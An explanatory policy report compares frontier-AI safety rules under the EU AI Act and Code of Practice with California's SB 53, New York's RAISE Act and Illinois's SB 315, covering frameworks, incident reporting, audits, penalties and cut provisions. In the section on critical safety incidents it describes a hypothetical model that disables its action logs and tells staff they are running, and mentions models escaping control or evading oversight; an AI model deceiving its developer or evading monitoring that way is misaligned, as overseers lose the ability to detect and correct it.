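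Qualified outside evaluators who don't depend on the company financially must also test the model before release. This goes further than a paperwork audit because the evaluators examine the model itself. The chapter (Samwald et al.) allows two exceptions. A company that has searched early and still found no qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, but must count the missing evaluation as an added uncertainty when judging the risk. The other exception covers a model at least as safe as a suitable reference model, which broadly means that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and creates no materially different danger.

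Under the second exception, any model on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never went through the Code's assessment, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. In practice, the Code treats the risks of mid-2025 models as a tolerable baseline. The most capable new models will exceed that baseline, so the exception mainly helps companies whose models are no more capable than older ones.

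The duties continue after release. Companies must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with minimal safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish unwelcome findings, and can normally delay publication of those findings by no more than 30 business days. Companies must update the report on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. The deadline for a first incident report to the AI Office depends on the harm.

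| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

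The same deadlines apply when the company only reasonably suspects that its model was involved. These rules set specific time limits for the Act's requirement to act "without undue delay," so officials can check whether a company has complied.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, with sensitive material removed, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The European approach therefore relies more on officials reading confidential documents than on scrutiny by journalists and researchers. If the AI Office lacks the staff or the will to read those documents, outsiders have little information to check for themselves.

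### The Code's legal status and its signatories

Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. But the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. When enforcing the Act against signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. The Commission's *General FAQ* on signing promised leniency to companies that needed time to implement every measure, and confirms that signatories may withdraw at any time.

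A company that doesn't sign the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The FAQ suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code is therefore the standard in practice even for companies that reject it, although they can argue that a different method works as well.

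The Act does not list breaking a promise in the Code as a ground for a fine. To impose one, the Commission would have to show that the company had infringed the Act or obstructed its enforcement. For instance, if a signatory released a model that failed the company's own criteria, the Commission could argue that it had not mitigated systemic risk as Article 55 requires, and cite the company's framework as evidence.

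About 26 companies signed the code at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including those five companies and Anthropic. The total is a poor measure of safety, because the safety chapter is relevant only to the few signatories that develop the most advanced models.

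xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It has to demonstrate by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign at all, and it was still missing from the list in September 2026. Well-known Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were missing too. Refusing to sign doesn't free a company from the Act, and The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) names Meta among the companies whose models the rules cover. In August 2026 Meta did accept an EU code of practice, according to De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, but that is a separate code about labelling AI-generated content.

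The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years. Any revision needs new signatures, so a company can decline a stricter version. In July 2026 OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in 2026, but the Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to the articles on classification, supervisory powers or fines for these models.

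### The Commission's powers on paper

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. Providers therefore deal with one regulator instead of 27 national ones. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

The European Commission's mildest power is to demand documents. *Article 91* covers the records that a provider keeps under the Act and any further information officials need to assess compliance. The scientific panel can prompt such a request if it gives good reasons. If the answers are insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. The office can bring in independent experts and request access to the model,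 including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Without this power, officials could read only what companies sent them and would have trouble noticing that a company had never run a particular test.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores such a request can face a fine. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

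The article's clause on requesting compliance, though, names Article 53, on documentation and copyright, and Article 54, on representatives of companies based outside the EU, but not Article 55, which sets out the systemic-risk duties. Read literally, the clause does not let the Commission make a provider carry out those duties. The Commission can request mitigation, but only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such precondition, only the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can still fine a provider for infringing Article 55.

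The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, compared with $1 million for a catastrophic incident in California. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear its side before deciding. It must also consider the company's commitments under the Code when setting the amount. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

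### Which duties go beyond disclosure

Some of the EU's requirements are only about disclosure. A company could notify the Commission, document its model and report incidents while truthfully saying that it had done nothing to reduce the risks. But Article 55 also requires companies to test their models, mitigate systemic risks and secure the weights. Because these three duties are in the law itself, they bind Meta, which did not sign the Code, as much as the companies that did.

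The requirement for outside evaluators and the rule against proceeding with a model whose risk is unacceptable also pass this test, but both come from the Code. The latter is the closest the EU comes to a safety standard for release. Moses's complaint that California sets no substantive standard for release only partly applies to the EU, because a signatory must reach an acceptable level of risk, but neither the Act nor the Code specifies that level.

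It is harder to tell how much of this developers would have done anyway. Leading companies already did some of it voluntarily, and they have commercial reasons to protect weights that are expensive to produce. Without a legal requirement, they would be less likely to send a regulator unredacted reports, accept evaluators they do not control, give officials access to source code or submit to possible recalls, because each of these gives other people power over them. These parts of the European rules are the strongest evidence of commitment, provided that the Commission is willing to use them.

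Most of the leading Western developers accepted the safety chapter even though they could have tried to prove compliance in other ways, which suggests that it was not an extreme burden. xAI accepted the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, which suggests that at least one frontier developer found the safety commitments easier to live with than the rest of the Code. Companies may also have signed to avoid the closer scrutiny that came with not signing, so their acceptance does not show that the duties are trivial.

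## What California, New York and Illinois require

The three American statutes share most of their wording and take a different approach from the EU's. They require a large developer to publish an account of how it tests its models and reduces their risks, and then to do what it has published. None of them directly requires the testing or risk reduction itself. California created this arrangement in SB 53, and New York and Illinois adopted it with additions.

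### Who falls under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards that total, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the training into stages. New York's definition is nearly identical, and it excludes businesses that only use, host or build products on other companies' models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's alert *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

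Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. The $500 million revenue test covers the previous calendar year and counts affiliates' revenue, so it includes a small laboratory owned by a big corporation but excludes a start-up with billions in investment and little revenue, no matter how capable its model is.

The law deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

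- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful federal activities, falls in share prices, and risks from information that is already public in much the same form. It is much narrower than the EU's idea of systemic risk. It would not cover a million small frauds, because no single one is large enough, or a bridge collapse that resulted from a model's bad engineering advice.

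From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and the two classes of developer, but only the legislature can change them. SB 53 also provides for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, if the legislature funds it. This part of the law places no duty on developers.

### The safety framework and the reports

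A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework. It has to describe the company's approach to ten matters:

- drawing on national, international and industry standards
- setting the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
- reducing the risks that the assessments reveal
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it widely inside the company
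- having third parties assess the risks and the safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing the company internally so that staff carry all this out
- managing catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The topics are compulsory, but each company decides what to write about them. California's bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from the week the legislature finished work on the bill. Developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could address the item on third parties by explaining that it doesn't use any.

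The duty to comply has more force because it makes a published promise legally binding. For example, a company's framework might promise that outside biologists will examine any model that scores above a certain level on a virology test. If the company releases such a model without that review, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. But if the company sets the level so high that no model will reach it, the attorney general has nothing to enforce unless the company has also misled people about the danger.

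Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and may change them at any time. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company could therefore relax a threshold, release a model under the relaxed rule and explain the change up to a month later. Outsiders would at least learn of the change and the company's stated reason for it. When frameworks were voluntary, companies did not have to disclose either.

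Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer need only give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much third-party evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document developers commonly publish with a new model.

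A company that uses a model only internally does not have to publish a transparency report, because it has not released the model. Instead, SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This gives the state some information before release, when only a developer's own staff may know about its most capable model. But officials do not receive the test results, and the law sets no minimum for how thorough the assessment must be.

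Companies may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted material for five years. SB 53 does not require them to show it to the state.

The law also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Companies decide what their frameworks contain, but they cannot set this standard of honesty themselves. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

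### What counts as a critical safety incident

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. How much the state will learn from these reports depends on the definition, which covers four kinds of event:

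- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or "exfiltration" (removal from the company's systems), if it "results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine its controls or monitoring, provided that this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and also "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

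Apart from deception, every event on this list involves harm that has already happened. Under SB 53, a developer would not have to report the theft of its model's weights unless someone was later injured or killed as a result. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report such a theft, even if no one is harmed. A model that copied itself to outside servers would also not meet California's test for loss of control unless it injured someone.

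The wording on catastrophic risk is less clear. The term refers to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the natural reading is that the harm must reach that scale. Under that reading, a company would not have to report an autonomous cyberattack that cost hospitals $200 million but injured nobody, unless it also involved deception of the developer. A lawyer could argue that smaller harms may result from the same risk, but the company decides first which reading to follow.

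The clause on deception is the one most likely to give officials an early warning. Suppose a model working on a company's software switches off the logs that record its actions, then tells staff that the logs are running. The company would have to report this behaviour if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody had been hurt. It would not have to report the same behaviour in a safety test designed to bring out deception. This exclusion keeps routine research results out of the system, but the company still decides whether deception in ordinary use is serious enough to report, and the state would rarely hear of cases the company judged immaterial.

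The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 has a second, wider definition of the same term. This version applies to general-purpose models of any size and includes theft of model weights that damages property (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, full text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). It helps determine which employees the chapter protects but does not affect what companies must report.

An incident report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports through the online portal that developers use, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as confidential. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. The CalMatters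 reporter Khari Johnson (2025) points out that the public will therefore not learn which models were involved.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, and no contract can forbid such reports. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who found the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

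Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give anyone who files a report monthly updates, and must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses.

If an employee shows in court that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A successful employee can recover attorney's fees, and courts can grant temporary relief while a case continues. These remedies are stronger than any the law offers against a weak framework.

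Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches of the safety and reporting rules, and only from large frontier developers. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident or not following its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic transparency reports, but the Act provides no civil penalty if they don't.

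These penalties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million penalty would be about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of them and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, though SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation.

### What New York adds

The amended RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, closely follows SB 53. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance except for the Illinois audit, and the texts support this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word.

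New York requires developers to report the same events as California does, but sooner. They have 72 hours from deciding that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. The second starting point makes it harder for a company to delay a report by prolonging its internal investigation.

New York also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. The statement must give the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the details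 change or the model gets a new owner.

The Act gives the state no safety grounds for refusing a filing, although the requirement resembles a licence. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, a small sum for a large developer. The public list of registered developers is probably the more useful result, since California has no equivalent record of which companies its law covers.

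New York's regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office can make rules to implement the Act and can consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers provide information after an incident or send their frameworks directly to the office. Developers need its approval to depart from the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas California lets them choose their own schedule. California's emergency office can recognise equivalent federal reporting rules but has no general power to write rules under SB 53.

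This rulemaking power could matter more than any of New York's other additions, because officials could demand more information without new legislation. But the Act's examples all concern reporting, and no provision expressly lets the office decide how safe a model must be.

New York's framework requirement is worded slightly more strictly than California's. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics, while in California it must describe how it "approaches" them. That may give New York better grounds for rejecting a vague document, though a detailed framework can still be lax. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amended Act has no whistleblower section, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

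### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) combines whistleblower protections like California's with New York's 72-hour deadline, registration requirement and scale of fines. It defines a critical safety incident the same way the other two states do. Developers report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and renew their registration every year.

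The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and undergo an audit start a year later. The Act gives no separate start date for transparency reports. An alert from the law firm McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, gives 2028 as their start date. Read literally, the Act seems to require at least the basic report from 2027. But a large developer's risk summaries depend on assessments made under its framework, and Illinois will not require a framework until 2028. The uncertainty matters little in practice because California already requires the same reports.

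The annual audit is the main addition. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents it as a move from relying on what developers report about themselves to independent verification. What the auditor verifies is compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which means checking whether the developer:

- has published a framework that covers the ten topics and has kept it up to date
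- follows that framework
- publishes its transparency reports, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form
- sends the state its summaries of risks from internal use
- avoids false or misleading statements about risk and compliance
- redacts published documents only for the permitted reasons

Incident reporting, registration and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them. But the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor can check whether staff followed that procedure. The Act does not require the auditor to determine whether the company met the 72-hour deadline.

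The NYU Stern Center's description, that auditors check companies against "their own standards", is therefore slightly too narrow. An auditor could fault a framework that left out cybersecurity, or a transparency report that misrepresented a test. But the Center is right that if a company honestly describes and follows a lax framework, the auditor has no breach to report. The auditor's recommendations are about how to comply better with Section 10, and need not address whether the company's thresholds are sensible.

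Within those limits, the audit is fairly demanding. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the rules. Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require them to read sensitive documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

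The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an audit firm that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

Lawmakers also worried about auditors' competence. At a hearing in May 2026, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, John Curran, complained that nothing in the draft would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Amendments then clarified who could do the work, and the final Act requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. TechNet, a technology industry association, raised similar doubts even after the changes. The Act creates no system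 for accrediting auditors, so the first disputes may be about whether a particular firm qualifies.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. Officials can request access, but the Act again allows redactions. The auditor may therefore know more about a company's compliance than the state does. A developer that fails to have the audit done can face the same fines as one that breaks the framework.

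All three states would let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead of some or all of the state law. In California and New York, this option applies to incident reporting. In Illinois, it applies to the whole Act, but the federal rule must also require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A federal law that only required companies to publish documents would not meet that condition.

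### The four regimes side by side

The table sorts the main duties by who decides what a company has to do. "Disclosure" means the company must give information to the public or officials. "Own promises" means it must follow its own framework, so the duty is only as demanding as that framework. "Outside standard" means a law, or a code written by others, sets the requirement, even if only in general terms. "Code" marks EU duties whose detail comes from the voluntary Code of Practice.

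| Duty | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide a safety framework | Disclosure, mainly to the AI Office (Code) | Disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure, from 2028 |
| Follow the framework | Own promises (Code) | Own promises | Own promises | Own promises, from 2028 |
| Test models for severe risks | Outside standard | Own promises | Own promises | Own promises, from 2028 |
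| Reduce severe risks | Outside standard, with no fixed level of safety | Own promises | Own promises | Own promises, from 2028 |
| Protect model weights | Outside standard | Own promises | Own promises | Own promises, from 2028 |
| Use outside evaluators | Outside standard, with exceptions (Code) | Own promises | Own promises | Own promises, from 2028 |
| Report on each new model | Disclosure, mainly to the AI Office (Code) | Disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure |
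| Send regular summaries of risks from internal use | No separate duty | Disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure |
| Report serious incidents | Disclosure, within 2 to 15 days (Code) | Disclosure, within 15 days | Disclosure, within 72 hours | Disclosure, within 72 hours |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No equivalent in Article 55 | Outside standard | Outside standard | Outside standard |
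| Protect whistleblowers | General EU law | Outside standard | Not in the Act | Outside standard |
| Register the company or notify officials of a model | Disclosure | None | Disclosure | Disclosure |
| Undergo an annual compliance audit | None | None | None | Outside check on disclosure and own promises, from 2028 |

The three states set some standards themselves, but these cover honesty and the treatment of employees. On testing, safeguards and security, the states hold each developer to what it has chosen to promise. The EU sets at least a general standard on each of these, though signatories of the Code also choose their own criteria for acceptable risk.

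The state laws go further than the EU's rules in a few respects. They provide for regular summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, and Illinois requires an annual audit of whether a company kept its commitments. The EU's Code gives signatories ten days to report a death caused by loss of control of a model, and New York and Illinois give developers less time.

### What the laws add to voluntary practice

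California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that "not all developers" were reporting consistently or in enough detail. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, had also made promises to governments by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would keep models below those thresholds, invest in security and test their models before release. Most of SB 53's ten topics have a counterpart in that document.

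The Seoul text went further than the state laws in one respect, because the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews risks when deciding on a release, but never requires it to decide against release. A company that copies its Seoul promise into its framework must keep it or face a penalty, but no state law requires the company to include the promise, and it can later remove it if it publishes a reason.

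Making frameworks legally binding could weaken them. When they were voluntary, an ambitious promise brought good publicity and little legal risk. Now a company can be fined for breaking a precise promise but not for making a vague one, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer words like "may" and "as appropriate". New York's demand for detail works against this, and a company would be embarrassed to publish a framework that is plainly less detailed than a competitor's or its own previous version. Changes to the frameworks will show whether these pressures are enough.

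The laws go beyond the Seoul commitments most clearly in their provisions outside the framework requirement. The Seoul signatories agreed to share sensitive details with trusted bodies, including their home governments, "as appropriate", which left the timing and content to them. State law sets a schedule for internal-use summaries and deadlines for incident reports, and it penalises large developers that miss them. It also covers companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments and signatories that want to withdraw. An employee who believes that a company has broken its framework now has legal protection when taking the evidence to California's attorney general, who can act on it.

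Some of these additions burden developers much more than others. For a developer that already published a framework and system cards, the publication rules require little more than extra drafting and legal review. The narrow definition of an incident also keeps the burden of reporting low. The Illinois audit is a more substantial requirement, because each year an auditor can read unredacted records and publish a finding of non-compliance. Leading developers had let outsiders test some of their models, but the Seoul commitments never required this kind of access.

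## What was cut before the rules became law

Before Illinois adopted its annual audit, California's legislature had voted for one in 2024 and an early draft of New York's RAISE Act had contained another, but neither became law. Stronger duties were also cut, including a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, which both legislatures passed but both governors refused to accept. The bill texts show what was cut and roughly when, but the reasons are harder to establish because most of the bargaining took place in private.

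### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as versions that a company had fine-tuned at great expense. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer, before training, to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

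At its core, the bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and banned them from releasing or commercially using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court would have considered how good its protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models. A company could therefore have lost in court even if it had followed a lax protocol exactly. The most important difference between the two texts is that SB 53 has no such test.

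The attorney general could have sued for damages and for a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a new model at the $100 million threshold, that meant up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The state could collect the civil penalty only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. As written, the bill did not limit injunctions to cases where someone had already been harmed, so the attorney general could also have asked a court to stop a dangerous release.

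The bill had already been softened in August 2024, when Wiener dropped a proposed regulatory division and limited the penalties for careless practices that had not yet led to harm, after Anthropic and others asked for changes. It still had wide support in the legislature. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Opposition came mainly from the technology industry, as the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) indicates.

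Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about how AI was developing. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

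Newsom's veto message does not mention the audit, the shutdown requirement or the duty of care. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold, leaves out smaller models and does not take into account what customers do with a model. It therefore kept the features he had criticised, while dropping several that he had not objected to. His complaint about stringent standards applies less to SB 53, because its standards are looser. His call for severe consequences is harder to reconcile with its maximum penalty of $1 million. He had also cited the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing as one reason not to rush, but within a year the federal government had renamed the institute and changed its brief.

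One of the bill's co-sponsors, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a California State Senate press release. He added that the campaign was just getting started.

The version of SB 53 that the Senate passed in spring 2025 dealt with whistleblowers and the public computing cluster, so the bill did not begin as a cut-down SB 1047. Wiener added the transparency duties in July, along with an annual audit that would have started in 2030. The bill that passed in September no longer included the audit or the original top penalty of $10 million.

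| Provision | SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | SB 53, as signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None |
| Models posing an unreasonable risk | Release and commercial use forbidden | No ban |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | None |
| Annual independent audit | From 2026 | None |
| Injunctions against developers that break the safety rules | Attorney general may seek them | No provision |
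| Civil penalties | Up to 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost, if there is harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
| Theft of model weights | Report within 72 hours if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Report within 15 days, and only if it results in death or injury |
| Checks by cloud providers on large customers | Required | None |

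SB 1047 would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. A state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year by regulation, subject to the board's approval. SB 53 leaves such changes to the legislature.

SB 53 kept whistleblower protection, but for fewer people than SB 1047 would have protected. SB 1047 covered employees in general, and it counted corporate officers as employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. An employee could go to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that any AI model posed an unreasonable risk, even if the model was too small for the bill's other rules and the company had broken no law. SB 53 covers only employees who work on such risks. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*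 (Winshell, 2025). A contractor who tests a model for biological risks would have had protection under SB 1047, but SB 53's special rules cover her only if she also counts as an employee.

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. This is plausible, because companies had fought very similar terms in SB 1047, but the account does not show which company asked for which cut. The late changes also followed a veto, so Wiener had a reason to remove anything that might provoke another.

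Some changes strengthened the law. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new model and to regularly summarize the risks from internal use, and SB 1047 had no equivalent of either. SB 1047's penalties depended on harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a fine for a missing document. SB 53 is therefore easier to enforce against small failures, but it gives the state much less power over a company that is about to release something dangerous.

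### New York: from the June bill to the March amendment

Published accounts differ on whether the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required audits. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists third-party audits among the bill's requirements, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers had removed the audit requirement in an earlier amendment.

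MultiState is right. The legislature itself removed the audit requirement, before the governor became involved. New York reprints a bill with a new letter each time lawmakers amend it. In the print numbered S. 6953-A, from the New York State Senate, section 1421(4) requires large developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. In the next print, A. 6453-B, which AGORA reproduces in full, section 1421(4) covers the reporting of safety incidents, and no section mentions an audit. The amending law of 2026, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, identifies the text it repeals as that of the two "B" prints, so this is the version the legislature passed.

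The "B" print also dropped the "A" print's whistleblower section, which set penalties of up to $10,000 per employee, payable to anyone who suffered retaliation. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the lower house, told MultiState that existing New York labour law already covered most, if not all, of that conduct. Lawmakers also made it harder to hold a developer responsible when somebody else used its model to do harm. The "A" print required only that the developer's activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The "B" print required that those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and that better design or safeguards could have prevented or reduced the damage.

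The second round of cuts came from Governor Kathy Hochul. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature then passes a separate bill changing it, a procedure known as chapter amendments. Hochul first proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). MultiState reports that she threatened a veto otherwise. In her signing memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she said the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". After an apparent stalemate, legislators won back a few of their terms. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

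| Provision | Earlier print (S. 6953-A) | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of models posing an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Forbidden | No ban |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
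| Smaller models distilled from frontier models | Covered | Covered above $5 million in compute cost | Not covered as such |
| Annual independent audit | Required | None | None |
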